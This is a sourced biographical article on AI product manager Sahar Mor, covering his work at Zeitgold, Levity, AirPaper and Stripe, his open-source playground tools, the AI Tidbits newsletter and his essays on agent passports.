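# Sahar Mor: career in AI products and the founding of AI Tidbits

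## Who Sahar Mor is and what the public record shows

Sahar Mor is an engineer turned product manager who has worked on artificial intelligence products for more than a decade. He writes *AI Tidbits*, a newsletter about new AI research for people who build software with AI. Earlier, he served in Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence and managed engineers at startups. He also held early product jobs at Zeitgold, an accounting software company, and Levity, which sold tools for automating office work. He then founded AirPaper, a service that extracted data from invoices, and later joined the payments company Stripe.

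Mor's career is of interest because he both builds AI products and explains AI research to other people who build them. On his GitHub profile, a copy of which is kept by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, he says he aims to bring the latest AI to a wide public through writing and free software. He describes a narrower audience in his author's note for *AI Tidbits* in Reletter's newsletter directory, where he says he is helping "AI researchers and builders make sense of AI". Builders are people who make products with AI models, often models that another company trained. Mor did this himself at AirPaper, whose product ran on a model from OpenAI.

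Most public information about Mor's jobs before the newsletter comes from two undated, one-paragraph contributor biographies on technology news sites, RTInsights' *Sahar Mor* and VentureBeat's *Sahar Mor, Stripe*. Both are almost certainly based on text that Mor supplied.

### From Unit 8200 to Stripe

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Its soldiers intercept and analyse communications and also work in cyber security and cyber operations. The head of a cyber-training company says in *The Best in Cyber* (2023), a sponsored article in Israel Hayom, that the unit can train soldiers quickly because it takes the brightest recruits. Many Israeli technology workers list their service there on their CVs for much the same reason that others list a selective university.

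Both biographies describe Mor as having been an engineering manager "in early-stage startups and at the elite Israeli intelligence unit", which, taken strictly, means he held that role in the unit. The phrase lists the startups first, but his military service probably came before them, since Israelis usually enter the unit as conscripts soon after school. None of these biographies names the startups, mentions a school or university, or gives exact dates for any job.

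He moved from managing engineers to product management. A product manager works out what the product should do and for whom, and which features the engineers should build first. In McKinsey's *Tamar Yehoshua on product leadership in the age of AI*, Yehoshua, president of product and technology at the workplace AI company Glean, said that a good product manager learns from customers, colleagues and the team rather than arriving with a finished strategy. Choosing which features to build is a large part of the work. She said that only a few ever change the course of a business, and that she had built many that nobody used.

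AI products make the job harder because a generative model may answer the same question differently each time, whereas conventional software normally returns the same output for the same input. Somebody therefore has to decide how good the answers must be, and how to measure them, before customers can rely on the product. Yehoshua said that many companies stall after the demonstration stage, partly because they do not know how to measure quality. She also expected AI to blur the line between the two professions by making it easier for product managers to write code and for engineers to write product requirements.

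Mor had already worked in both engineering and product management. He calls himself "an engineer turned PM" on GitHub, and RTInsights lists his post at Levity as "founding PM/engineer". His VentureBeat biography leaves "engineer" out of the Levity title and describes him as a founding product manager at both Zeitgold and Levity.

"Founding" in such a title normally means that someone joined when the company was very small, often as the first person in that job, and does not mean that they founded it. The biographies are consistent with this reading, since they use "founder" or "founded" only for AirPaper. One of Levity's founders was Thilo Huellmann, whom Kaul introduces as co-founder and chief technology officer in *Thilo Huellmann, CTO of Levity, on using no-code AI for workflow automation*. Mor was therefore most likely an early employee at two companies and the founder of a third.

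The RTInsights text gives the clearest order for these three jobs, placing Levity after Zeitgold and listing AirPaper as the current job. At Zeitgold, according to VentureBeat, Mor built and expanded the company's "human-in-the-loop" product. In such a process, software does part of a task and people check, correct or complete its output. Levity offered no-code AutoML, which is software that lets people who can't program train a machine-learning model on their own examples. Its models handled images, documents and text.

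For AirPaper, Mor used GPT-3, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in 2020. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and can read and write language. A customer's program would send an invoice to AirPaper through an API, an interface that lets one program use another's service. AirPaper would return the contents as named fields, such as the supplier, the date and the total. This conversion is usually called document extraction. AirPaper advertised on its website, *Automated document extraction powered by Large Language Models*, that customers could connect to the API in under five minutes and "remove your humans-in-the-loop".

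Mor next worked at Stripe. VentureBeat describes him as a product manager there, "leading strategic data initiatives", which does not show how much of his work concerned AI. Neither contributor biography mentions *AI Tidbits*. On his GitHub profile, Mor names the newsletter, gives Stripe as his employer and says that he publishes a weekly round-up of AI news. He therefore wrote it while working at Stripe, at least for a time.

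According to the same profile, he is working on a way to automate phone calls with LLM agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or websites on a person's behalf. The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *Privacy for Agentic AI*, described such systems as "doing things on our behalf with some degree of autonomy". For example, an agent could call a restaurant, answer the questions and book the table, rather than only draft a script for the call. Mor's interest in agents also shows in *Sahar Mor*, his profile on Product Hunt, a site where users vote for new software. He calls himself an "AI Product Manager" there, and four of the eight products he had recently supported were for building, testing or working with agents.

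### How far the biographies can be dated

The articles published with the two contributor biographies would show when the biographies were written, but neither page lists any. Their dates have to be inferred from their wording, with some help from the two profiles that can be dated.

| Where the text appears | Experience | Stripe or AirPaper | Evidence of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTInsights | 12 years | AirPaper is the current job | Mentions GPT-3, so 2020 or later |
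| VentureBeat | 13 years | Stripe is the current job | Mentions GPT-3; probably later than the RTInsights text |
| Reletter | "over a decade" | "recently at Stripe" | About January 2025 |
| Ecosyste.ms | No figure | "currently @ Stripe" | Copied on 30 June 2025 |

The mention of GPT-3 dates the text to 2020 at the earliest. In *GPT-3*, written that December, Dale (2020) reported that the model had made mainstream headlines "this year", and nobody could have sold a product based on it before 2020. If Mor wrote the 12-year version in 2020, he was counting his experience from 2008. If he wrote it later, the starting year moves later by the same amount.

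The Reletter entry is the most useful source for the latest date Mor's career could have started. It shows a newsletter issue from the end of October 2024 as two months old, so the entry dates from about January 2025. If "recently at Stripe" means that Mor had left by then, he must have written the VentureBeat text, which gives Stripe as his current job, before that date. Subtracting 13 years from January 2025 gives January 2012, so his career began between 2008 and the start of 2012, give or take a year because people round such figures. If he was still at Stripe in June 2025, the later limit moves by only about six months.

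Both biographies describe Mor's years of experience as engineering and product management work with AI products, but Zeitgold is the first employer that either one calls an AI company. The 12 or 13 years probably include the startups, his time in Unit 8200, or both. Mor does not say in either biography what he built in those years, so it is unclear how much of the early work involved AI. The figures support little more than the claim that he had spent over ten years in software, a good part of it on AI products.

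The difference between 12 and 13 years of experience may not show when Mor moved from AirPaper to Stripe. The VentureBeat page has the heading "Stripe", but its web address still contains the word "airpaper", so somebody probably set up the page while Mor was running AirPaper and changed the text afterwards. Whether they updated the years of experience at the same time is unknown. If they did, and Mor counted completed years on both occasions, the two texts were written less than two years apart and he changed jobs in between. If they changed only the employer, the 13 years date from his time at AirPaper and don't limit when he could have moved.

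### How much weight they can carry

The VentureBeat biography does little to confirm the RTInsights one, because it is a revision of the same text and would have repeated any error in the original. Both call AirPaper "a document intelligence API powered by GPT-3" and Zeitgold a "B2B AI accounting software company" (meaning it sold to other businesses), and they describe the military service in nearly identical words. The VentureBeat version adds that the company Deel acquired Zeitgold and drops the statement that Levity came second.

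That is not a reason to disbelieve them. The job titles are modest and specific, and the texts are consistent about his employers before Stripe. The AirPaper website also supports part of the account, since it advertises the kind of product Mor describes, though it does not name a founder. The claims about his own role, such as having "built and scaled" the Zeitgold product, rest on Mor's word alone. Contributor biographies are a form of advertising, and their writers have an incentive to present shared achievements as their own.

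The one unresolved conflict is whether Mor still worked at Stripe. The Reletter entry lists Mor as a recent employee, while the GitHub profile, which Ecosyste.ms copied some months later, says "currently @ Stripe". The times Ecosyste.ms records for its last update and its last synchronisation with GitHub are a thousandth of a second apart, so the later date shows only when a program fetched the profile. Mor could have written those words a year or more earlier and never changed them, so the Reletter entry is the better guide to Mor's position in early 2025.

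## Automating paperwork: Zeitgold, Levity and AirPaper

Zeitgold, Levity and AirPaper all sold ways to cut the time people spend reading documents and copying their contents into other software. An invoice shows how their methods differed. Suppose a café in Berlin buys coffee beans for €200 and paper filters for €20. The wholesaler adds 7% value added tax to the beans and 19% to the filters, and sends a PDF with a total of €237.80. Somebody then has to record seven things in the café's books: the supplier, the date, the two items, the two tax rates and the total.

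A person can do this in a minute or two. Conventional software struggles because every supplier lays out its invoices differently. A programmer can write a rule that takes the number to the right of the word "Total", but the rule fails when a supplier writes "Amount due" or prints a subtotal first.

### Zeitgold: software with people behind it

Jan Deepen, Stefan Jeschonnek and Kobi Eldar founded Zeitgold in 2015. Deepen and Jeschonnek had earlier co-founded the payments company SumUp, and Eldar, like Mor, had served in Unit 8200. Zeitgold sold to cafés, restaurants and shops, most of which had 3 to 20 employees, according to Teaserclub, an online directory of company deals.

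Zeitgold handled most of a small business's paperwork. It archived documents, kept the books, ran payroll, paid invoices, collected debts and sent data to the owner's tax adviser, according to FinSMEs' *Zeitgold Raises €4.2M in Seed Funding* (2017). The owner was supposed to need less than ten minutes a day on a smartphone and save about ten hours a week, according to Tech.eu's *German fintech startup Zeitgold raises €4.2 million to help small businesses*. Tech.eu also described the service as a combination of AI and "expert knowledge", which fits Mor's description of his product there as human-in-the-loop.

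The café owner would scan the wholesaler's invoice with Zeitgold's app or leave the paper copy in a "Zeitgold box" for collection. The software would then look for a matching payment of €237.80 in the café's bank account. Tech.eu's *Israeli-German startup Zeitgold closes €27 million Series B for automated accounting platform* describes this matching step. It is not publicly known how many people at Zeitgold handled what the software couldn't read or match, or which entries they checked.

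The café had almost nothing to set up, and a person could catch many errors before they reached the books. But each new customer brought more documents to check, so Zeitgold's wage bill would grow with its sales unless the software did a larger share of the work. The product manager of such a service has to decide which entries staff should check and how to use their corrections to improve the software. Mor's claim to have built and scaled the product presumably refers to work like this.

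Zeitgold claimed that its platform could record 80% of bookkeeping entries to a higher standard than people, according to *Automated bookkeeping co Zeitgold raises €27m* (Globes, May 2020). A company description reproduced by Parsers VC, a startup database, contains a weaker claim, that the product gives tax advisers "booking suggestions" for more than 80% of entries and saves them over 50% of their time on average. If advisers could have accepted every suggestion without checking it, and the other entries had taken no longer than average, they would have saved about 80% of their time. The lower figure suggests they still had to check the suggestions, or that the software left them the slowest entries.

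In May 2020 Zeitgold had 120 employees, had just raised €27 million and planned to hire more. *US start-up buys Zeitgold* (Schmidtgen, 2021) reported that in July the company dropped its accounting software for restaurants and laid off 75 people in Berlin and Tel Aviv. That was more than 60% of the staff if the headcount had not changed since May. Eldar had already told Globes that many customers were losing much of their income in the pandemic.

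The company had also been losing money for years. The data company Dealroom estimated its losses for 2018 to 2020 at €37.9 million in total, according to the entry *Zeitgold* on a Spanish government startup portal, or about three-quarters of the €51.2 million it had raised. The estimates don't separate the cost of checking documents from other costs, so they don't show whether the human-in-the-loop product made Zeitgold unprofitable. In late 2019, Zeitgold launched a version for tax advisers in which the adviser reviewed the suggestions, so the customer paid for some of the checking.

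Deel, an American company that handles international hiring and payroll, bought Zeitgold in August 2021. Zeitgold's investors received Deel shares, according to Orrick (2021), the law firm that advised Deel. The price is not public. Deel said in its announcement, *We struck gold! Zeitgold is now a part of Deel*, published by Simic, that Zeitgold's "document understanding AI stack" would help it process payroll for more clients. Some of the document technology therefore outlasted the restaurant business, though it is unclear whether this included any of Mor's work.

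### Levity: a model trained on the customer's examples

Gero Keil and Thilo Hüllmann founded Levity in 2020, according to Startbase's *Levity raises US$8.3 million*. Mor joined as a founding product manager and engineer, and by September of that year he had launched AirPaper. Unless he started before the official founding or did both jobs at once, he spent at most nine months at Levity. He had probably left Zeitgold before the July 2020 dismissals.

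Two of Zeitgold's founders, Deepen and Jeschonnek, invested in Levity's $8.3 million round. Tech.eu's *Berlin-based Levity emerges from stealth to bring no-code workflow automation to anyone* reports that a fund run by SumUp's founders had already taken part in Levity's first round. Mor may have found the job through these investors, but he does not say so in his biographies.

Levity's customers were office teams that sorted large numbers of documents, images or messages by hand. *Levity is a ‘no-code’ AI tool to let anyone create workflow automations* (2021) lists customer service, marketing, operations and human resources among the intended users. Users supplied their knowledge by labelling examples, instead of having a programmer write it as rules. According to Sacra's *Ops-led no-code ML automation*, they uploaded old emails, PDFs or images, labelled examples, started the training and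 sent the model's predictions to other software.

The café has too few invoices to make this worthwhile, but its tax adviser may have thousands. The adviser could label several hundred old ones as "food", "supplies" or "rent" and train a model to sort new ones. The model would probably label the wholesaler's invoice "food", even though it lists filters as well as beans. Tech.eu described Levity's models as recognising and classifying documents, so reading the €237.80 from the invoice might have needed a different kind of model.

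To train a model that extracts fields, people mark where each field appears on a large set of sample documents. Accelirate, an automation company, gives 1,000 documents as an example. Most of the work therefore comes before the first useful result, and careless labelling can spoil the model. After training, each new document takes little work as long as it resembles the samples.

Such models tend to fail on unfamiliar documents. *Potential of Large Language Models For Insurance Document Data Extraction*, by Ader and Imran, describes the insurance-data company Cognisure, whose algorithms reached over 95% accuracy after training on thousands of document types. The company still needed a lot of manual work for types outside the training set. If 95% accuracy applied to each field separately, and errors in one field didn't affect the others, all seven entries for the café's invoice would be correct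 only about 70% of the time.

The best published evidence for Levity's product came from an early customer, the hearing-aid seller Hear.com, which reported saving eight hours a week for each employee on its operations team. This is only one customer, and Levity had good reason to choose a satisfied one. The report also dates from the company's public launch in January 2021, after Mor had started AirPaper, so it is weak evidence of his own contribution. Levity had then raised $1.7 million and was in closed beta, a trial open only to selected users, according to Startups Magazine's *Berlin-based startup to bring no-code AI workflow automation to anyone*. It later opened the trial to everyone and gained customers in fashion, property and shipping, according to one of its investors in Balderton Capital's *Levity raises $8.3m to bring the power of AI to businesses*.

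### AirPaper: a language model instead of templates

*Early Experience with GPT-3 Large Language Model Points to Uncertainty* (Desmond, 2021) gives the fullest account of how Mor built AirPaper. Desmond drew on an interview with Mor in Analytics India Magazine, so most of the details come from Mor. In the interview, Mor said he had learned about AI in Unit 8200, not at a university.

OpenAI began taking requests for access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and some developers who applied in the first weeks were still waiting the following March. Mor emailed OpenAI's chief technology officer a short description of himself and the product he had in mind. To get approved, he also had to write about the model's shortcomings and possible ways to reduce them. He launched AirPaper in September 2020.

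Mor started in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out a model before building an application. He adjusted his prompt, the instructions and text given to the model, until the results were good enough, then put it into his code as a template. For each document, optical character recognition (OCR) extracted the text from an image of the page. The code inserted that text into the template and sent the result to GPT-3. Mor said he had suggested that OpenAI automate some of the trial and error with prompts, and that OpenAI did so months later with its "instruct" models, which follow plain instructions more reliably. It is unknown whether his suggestion had any influence.

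AirPaper used GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on so much text that it could often treat "Amount due" and "Total" as the same thing. This meant that nobody had to label sample invoices or write rules for each supplier. AirPaper advertised this as "No templates. No nasty regexes." A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern programmers write to find a particular kind of text, such as a date.

The errors are harder to spot with this method. GPT-3 produces likely text, so it might return the pre-tax sum of €220 or a number that appears nowhere on the page. Either would look as tidy as the right answer. OCR can also mix up the columns of a table and put the price of the filters beside the beans. A program can catch some of these mistakes by checking that the items and the tax add up to the total, but this won't reveal a wrong supplier or date.

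There is little independent evidence of how well GPT-3 did this job. A contributor to the Global Investigative Journalism Network recalled that the Montreal journalist Roberto Rocha had got "lackluster" results when he tried GPT-3 on a similar task. The contributor expected better results from the later ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. Rocha's test did not involve AirPaper, and Mor may have got better results with a carefully tuned prompt and a single type of document.

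AirPaper's claims do not help settle the question. The company advertised "state of the art performance" but gave no benchmark results or accuracy figure and named no customers. It also promised that the service "gets smarter with every new document" and that it used customers' data only during the API call. These promises are hard to reconcile, because a system normally has to keep something from a document to learn from it.

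The service handled invoices in English and German. Customers could process 100 pages free and then paid by use, although AirPaper described the allowance in one place as a single trial and in another as 100 pages a month. It also announced that support for medical and insurance documents was coming soon. The medical documents included discharge notes and patient questionnaires, and the insurance documents included medical claims and loss runs, which list an insured customer's past claims. Errors in these documents could do more harm than errors in invoices. There is no sign that support for either group went on sale.

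AirPaper's boldest promise was that customers could "stop hiring human operations", the kind of work Mor had organised at Zeitgold. He knew from that job what checking involved, so the promise was an informed bet that language models had become good enough to do without it. But mistakes could go unnoticed without human checkers, so a careful customer would have kept somebody to review at least the large or unusual invoices. That customer would have needed less human work, but still some.

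It is not known when AirPaper ended, or whether it was still running when Mor joined Stripe. He still gave it as his current job under an article of 27 May 2021. Desmond, however, calls Mor the founder of "Stealth Co." in San Francisco in March 2021. That is a common placeholder for an unannounced startup, and it may have meant AirPaper or a new project.

### Mor's views on GPT-3 and on combining text with images

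In the Analytics India Magazine interview, Mor named a lack of suitable data for document processing as a difficulty he had faced. Several companies sold document-reading services, but he saw no open-source equivalent, so he was building DocumNet, which he called "an ImageNet equivalent for documents". ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled pictures researchers used to train and compare image-recognition models. A similar collection of documents would have given AirPaper and its competitors a common test. It is unclear whether he finished it.

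He also thought that GPT-3 should be regulated, though he called this tricky. OpenAI was regulating itself at the time, and Mor doubted that a company could be trusted to do so when its ethics conflicted with its revenue. He held this view even though his own product depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

In *DALL-E*, an article from May 2021, Mor (2021) explained OpenAI's new image generator and argued for multimodal AI, which combines text with images or sound. For example, he wrote, a model that looks for early-stage cancer in scans does less well without the patient's written records. He also described DALL-E's weaknesses, such as producing a picture of a bench with the word "peach" on it when asked for a bench in the shape of a peach. He regretted that there was no standard benchmark for measuring such a model's progress, and the same criticism could be made of AirPaper.

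His argument also applied to invoices. AirPaper gave GPT-3 only the text on the page, so the model had to infer what a person can see from the layout.

### Document extraction in 2026

Many current systems use the page image. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have replaced conventional OCR "for anything with a layout", according to LlamaIndex's *Best Vision Language Models for Document Parsing in 2026*. LlamaIndex has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a document reader that runs on such models. NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in a comparison that Berkowitz summarises in *PDF Data Extraction for Information Retrieval*. NVIDIA's own OCR-based system processed 8.47 pages a second on one graphics processor, against 0.26 for a vision-language model. The vision-language model also left out parts of complex tables and sometimes invented content. However,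 NVIDIA was testing how well people could later search the documents, which is not quite the same task as filling in the fields of an invoice.

Cheaper models are also now often good enough for this work. Wheeler (2026), in *Notes on document processing with LLMs*, advises against using the most capable models for extraction and recommends starting with small ones such as Gemini Flash-Lite. For those who want to skip OCR, he suggests NuExtract, which takes page images directly. A developer can now build much of what AirPaper sold in 2020 without special access.

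People still check the results. The City University of New York tells users of its extraction service to review all the text by hand (*OCR Document Extraction*). Restaurants, which were among Zeitgold's first customers, also still rely on human help. The meez Podcast's *Tony Aiazzi on bootstrapping, Over Easy Office, and bespoke chef knives* features Aiazzi, who worked in restaurant kitchens before co-founding Over Easy Office, explaining why restaurant invoices are still so messy to process. Teams in the Philippines and Colombia do some of that back-office work.

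## Open-source tools and the start of AI Tidbits

Mor's free software probably came before his newsletter. In May 2021, while he was running AirPaper, he wrote about DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. That September he started DALL-E Playground, which let people generate pictures with a similar model. The page *saharmor / dalle-playground* on RepositoryStats, which tracks projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists the project's creation date as 13 September 2021.

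Mor had developed the prompts for AirPaper in OpenAI's Playground, which he had needed OpenAI's permission to use. Anyone could use Mor's own playground, and because its code was open source, programmers could also change it and use it in their own products.

### How DALL-E Playground works

The tool has two parts, according to SourcePulse's *dalle-playground*. The frontend is the web page where the user types a description and sees the pictures. The backend runs the image model, which needs a more powerful computer than most people own, so Mor supplied a ready-made notebook for Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines.

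According to Mor's instructions on GitHub, the user starts the notebook, waits about two minutes for the model to load and copies a temporary web address from the output. The user then adds that address to the end of the link to Mor's web page and opens it, which connects the page to the right machine. If the user types "a bench in the shape of a peach", the kind of request DALL-E got wrong in Mor's article, the page sends the words to the machine at Google. The model makes the pictures there, and the page displays them.

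Colab's free version took over a minute to generate more than about two images, and the page timed out before they were ready. Mor advised people who wanted more to pay for Colab or to run the backend on a stronger machine, such as one rented from Amazon. They could also install both parts on their own computer. This was harder, especially for people running Linux inside Windows, who had to build one of the software libraries from source code.

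With this design, Mor didn't have to pay to generate other users' pictures, because GitHub hosted the page and each user supplied a machine. But he had to pay for the language model and synthetic speech in his project for automating phone calls. Partly for that reason, he asked for sponsorship on his GitHub profile, with a minimum of $10. As of 30 June 2025, he had never had a sponsor there, according to Ecosyste.ms' *saharmor*.

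The first version of the playground used DALL-E Mini, a smaller, open model that Boris Dayma had developed to imitate OpenAI's DALL-E. Mor later replaced it with Stable Diffusion V2, which Stability AI released in November 2022. He said the new model had just come out and was easy to add. He kept the old name, although neither model came from OpenAI. In June 2022, the project's description also misleadingly called the playground "based on OpenAI's DALL-E", wording preserved in a copy that another user made that month and Ecosyste.ms indexed. Mor's current description names Stable Diffusion and DALL-E Mini instead.

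### Whisper Playground and the ChatGPT list

Whisper Playground was a similar tool for speech. OpenAI made its speech-recognition model Whisper available for anyone to download in September 2022, so this time Mor could use the original model. In an early version of the instructions, preserved in GitHub's *Whisper Playground*, he promised that people could "instantly build" speech-to-text apps in 99 languages.

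That version sent the sound to the model in chunks. Mor suggested that other programmers could improve it by streaming the sound continuously and working out who was speaking. The tool later gained speaker identification, according to SourcePulse's *whisper-playground*. However, it can swap the speakers in one mode and miss speech shorter than a set interval in the other. Nobody has tested the playground in all 99 languages that Whisper accepts, so it may not work well in every one.

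Awesome-ChatGPT is a list of links. "Awesome" is the usual name on GitHub for a collection of recommended resources. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-chatgpt* lists some of the entries, including a browser extension that adds ChatGPT to any text box, a tool for writing emails and a translator between two command languages. Other entries are example uses of ChatGPT, such as drafting a legal contract or getting fitness advice.

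Such a list needs regular work because new tools appear and old ones stop working. SourcePulse's *awesome-chatgpt* warns that some of the tools may depend on unofficial connections to ChatGPT. It lists the last update as "06/03/23", which could mean 6 March or 3 June 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the list covers little more than the chatbot's first six months.

Mor's profile also features three smaller projects. Anima turns text into video by generating pictures with Stable Diffusion and using a Google model to fill in the frames between them. Another playground transcribes speech in real time. The third, react-super-cmd, adds a searchable command menu to web apps and has no obvious connection with AI.

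### What the star counts show

GitHub users star a project to show that they like it or to find it again later. The table gives the star counts from Mor's profile in mid-2025 beside more recent ones. The recent counts for the two playgrounds come from two entries in a software directory, MeshKore's *dalle-playground* (2026) and *whisper-playground* (2026), and the recent count for the list comes from SourcePulse.

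| Project | Stars on 30 June 2025 | Later count | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Playground | 2,759 | 2,745 (May 2026) | June 2024 |
| Whisper Playground | 817 | 831 (May 2026) | September 2025 |
| Awesome-ChatGPT | 583 | 582 (January 2026) | March or June 2023 |

DALL-E Playground is by far the most popular of Mor's projects, with more than half of the 4,935 stars that Ecosyste.ms counted across all his repositories (the folders where GitHub keeps each project's code). In December 2024, RepositoryStats ranked the project in the top 4% of the nearly 600,000 repositories it tracked, and tenth among the 195 tagged "text-to-image".

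But a star doesn't show that somebody ran the software, since starring takes one click and many people star projects they never try. Others may have used Mor's web page without a GitHub account. A star also stays in the total until the user removes it or closes the account, so a high count may reflect interest from years ago. That seems to be the case with DALL-E Playground, which had 2,769 stars in December 2024 and has since lost slightly more stars than it has gained.

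The project's other figures are better evidence of use. By December 2024, GitHub users had made 595 copies of the code, known as forks, and opened 96 issues, mostly fault reports and questions. People who report faults have usually tried to run the program. Mor had also accepted 11 sets of proposed code changes. At least dozens of people had therefore probably done more than click a button, though these figures don't show how many made pictures with the tool. About half of the issues were still open, and the code had not changed for six months.

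### When and why AI Tidbits began

Neither Mor's GitHub profile nor Reletter gives a founding date for *AI Tidbits*. The earliest issue with a known date is the roundup for 17 to 24 October 2024, but the newsletter was well established by then. Reletter's entry from about January 2025 gives a total of 138 issues.

That count allows a rough estimate of when the newsletter began. The newest issue in Reletter's list dates from about November 2024, and the directory lists the newsletter as twice-weekly. At that pace, 138 issues would have taken about 16 months, so the first would have appeared in the summer of 2023. At one issue a week, Mor would have started in the spring of 2022. He published a weekly roundup plus other posts, so the real date is probably between the two. Reletter's list lacks at least one essay, from December 2024, and may lack earlier issues too, which would move the estimate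 back a little.

Mor's reason for starting the newsletter is also unclear, but he opened the weekly issues by saying that he sorted through "the firehose of AI research papers and tools" so that readers wouldn't have to. This is useful to people who build software with AI, because a new paper or free tool can change what they can make, and few of them have time to read everything.

Mor aimed the newsletter at a technical audience. On GitHub he advertises it as covering papers and techniques for "generative AI developers and researchers". In *The Great Web Rebuild*, Mor (2024) addressed his series on AI agents to the same two groups and said he wanted to help them understand and use agents. The earlier DALL-E Playground required less technical skill, since users could follow the Colab instructions without writing any code.

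### What subscribers received

The regular issue was the "AI Roundup", a selection of the week's papers and tools. In October 2024 each one ran from Thursday to Thursday. Mor also wrote "Deep Dives", which he described as short posts "offering a perspective on AI-related topics". One from late 2024 covered economies of scale for companies that train large AI models. Earlier ones covered consolidation in the AI industry, autonomous agents, and document extraction with LLMs, a subject he knew from AirPaper.

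In a third kind of post, similar to the ChatGPT list, Mor collected frameworks, tools and code libraries for a particular job and published them as a "toolkit". Bored Reading, a site that recommends articles, lists one toolkit for building AI agents with open-source software and another for building agents that speak. The same series includes his essays on how the web should change to suit agents, such as *Agent-Responsive Design*, which Bored Reading also lists. A toolkit goes out of date as quickly as a list on GitHub, but its date shows readers how old the advice is.

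Most of the recent issues in Reletter's entry were free, except "LinkedIn Highlights, Oct 2024", which was for paying subscribers. It covered five subjects, including open-source text-to-speech, answering questions from databases and the security of language models. The title suggests Mor was collecting things he had already posted on LinkedIn. If so, subscribers were paying mainly to have them in one place or to support the newsletter.

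Reletter lists two authors, Sahar Mor and Arthur Mor, and describes Arthur Mor's role as "curating the latest in AI". That sounds like work on the roundups, but the greeting in those issues uses the first person singular. It is unclear how the two divided the work. *The Great Web Rebuild* appeared under Sahar Mor's name alone.

### Readers and present state

The size of the readership is hard to establish. Sidestack's *Stanford GSB AI Research*, a directory page copied in June 2026, lists "100+" paying subscribers for *AI Tidbits* but does not date the figure. It gives no number for free subscribers, who normally far outnumber paying ones on Substack.

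Reletter also shows what appears to be the number of likes for each recent issue. The Deep Dive on economies of scale had 33, while the two roundups had 19 and 16. The sample is too small to prove much, but readers may have valued Mor's own opinions more than summaries, which they could get from many other newsletters.

Mentions by other newsletter writers are also modest signs of *AI Tidbits*' reputation among people who follow AI closely. According to the Sidestack page, a newsletter by three Stanford business school students recommends it alongside the investor Elad Gil's blog. Appelo's *The Ultimate Guide to 100 Best AI Newsletters on Substack in 2025* lists it among 12 newsletters outside the ranking, but gives the author's name as "Sarah Mor".

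It is unclear whether *AI Tidbits* still appears in 2026. The latest post that can be dated is the essay *Rewiring the Internet*, which Mor published in about February 2025, since Bored Reading listed it as five months old in early July. That list covers only the series on agents, so the weekly roundups may have continued later. The Sidestack page doesn't prove that the newsletter is still active, because a directory can keep listing a newsletter long after its last issue.

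## Stripe and the essays on payments by AI agents

When a customer pays by card on a website that uses Stripe, Stripe sends the request through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. The bank then approves or declines the payment. Mor's VentureBeat biography describes his work at Stripe only as "strategic data initiatives". In *Rewiring the Internet*, an essay on shopping by AI agents that the AI Accelerator Institute republished, he recalls working closely with card issuers to develop fraud prevention systems.

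Both descriptions may refer to the same work. Stripe has data on how a customer behaves at the checkout, while the bank knows what the cardholder usually buys. Each could catch more fraud with the other's information, but someone would have to agree with the banks on what to share and check whether it helped. Mor names no product and gives no results, so it is unclear what he achieved there.

### When he left

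Mor had almost certainly left Stripe by early 2025. In *Rewiring the Internet*, he writes about "my time as a PM at Stripe" in the past tense and treats ChatGPT's Tasks feature, which OpenAI released in January 2025, as new. The Reletter entry is consistent with this, as it lists Stripe as a recent job.

The mention of Stripe in the GitHub profile that Ecosyste.ms copied seems to have been out of date. The profile lists Mor's project Anima, which had 42 stars, but not Gemini Multimodal Playground, which he created on 13 December 2024. That project had 278 stars by May 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *gemini-multimodal-playground*, and Mor would probably have listed it if he had rewritten the profile after its release.

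Mor must have edited his profile after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because it lists Awesome-ChatGPT, and he was presumably at Stripe then. He was still running AirPaper in late May 2021, so he spent at most about three and a half years at Stripe. The month he joined is unknown.

### Later work

Most of Mor's projects from this period involve agents that speak. In November 2024 he made a small web page for setting up tests of voice agents, according to ecosyste.ms' *voice-lab-ui*. A month later he made Gemini Multimodal Playground, which lets people talk to Google's Gemini 2.0 model while sharing their camera or screen. As with DALL-E Playground, users supply their own access to the model, in this case through a key to Google's API, which was free at the time.

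Mor explains in the instructions for *Gemini Multimodal Playground* that the microphone can pick up Gemini's voice from the speakers, causing Gemini to interrupt itself. He advises users to wear headphones or turn interruptions off.

He was still publishing the newsletter in mid-September 2025. A copy of the *AI Tidbits* home page shows seven posts from early May until then, about three weeks apart on average. Four were monthly collections of LinkedIn highlights and none was a weekly roundup, so he had apparently dropped or paused that format. Much of the newsletter was now about writing software with AI, including a comparison of coding agents such as Devin, Codex and Cursor. The most popular of the seven posts, with 94 likes, was a new edition of his toolkit for building agents.

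It is unclear whether Mor has taken another job or started another company since Stripe. His Product Hunt profile gives a job title but no employer.

### Agent passports

Mor published *The Great Web Rebuild* on 12 December 2024, and the AI Accelerator Institute republished it. He argues in the essay that websites will have to stop treating all automated visitors as intruders. Many sites now use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, and limit requests from each internet address. Mor says he once failed a CAPTCHA three times before passing, while sophisticated bots often get through. These defences would also block an agent that a customer had sent to buy something.

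His alternative is the agent passport, a digital credential that shows whom an agent acts for and what it may do. He imagines a woman called Sarah whose agent books a family trip to Japan in December 2028. The agent presents its passport to three airlines, two hotels and a tour operator. Each uses cryptography to check that the passport is genuine, that it can be traced to Sarah and that it covers the booking. When one airline's system flags the rapid series of bookings as suspicious, the agent supplies further proof of Sarah's permission.

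The passport would separate permission to read data from permission to change it, so Sarah could let an agent look at her frequent-flyer account without letting it spend her points. An ordinary API key can have such limits too, but each company sets its own, and an airline normally can't tell from the key which person is behind a request. Mor wanted one credential that every site would accept, much as many sites now accept a Google login.

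He also proposed an Agent-to-Agent Communication Protocol (AACP), a common set of rules for communication between a customer's agent and a company's agent. The two agents would first exchange certificates from a trusted authority, much as a secure website sends its certificate to a browser today. They would then share their capabilities, preferred language and underlying AI model. Any action that changed something, such as a payment, would need a signature that others could check later.

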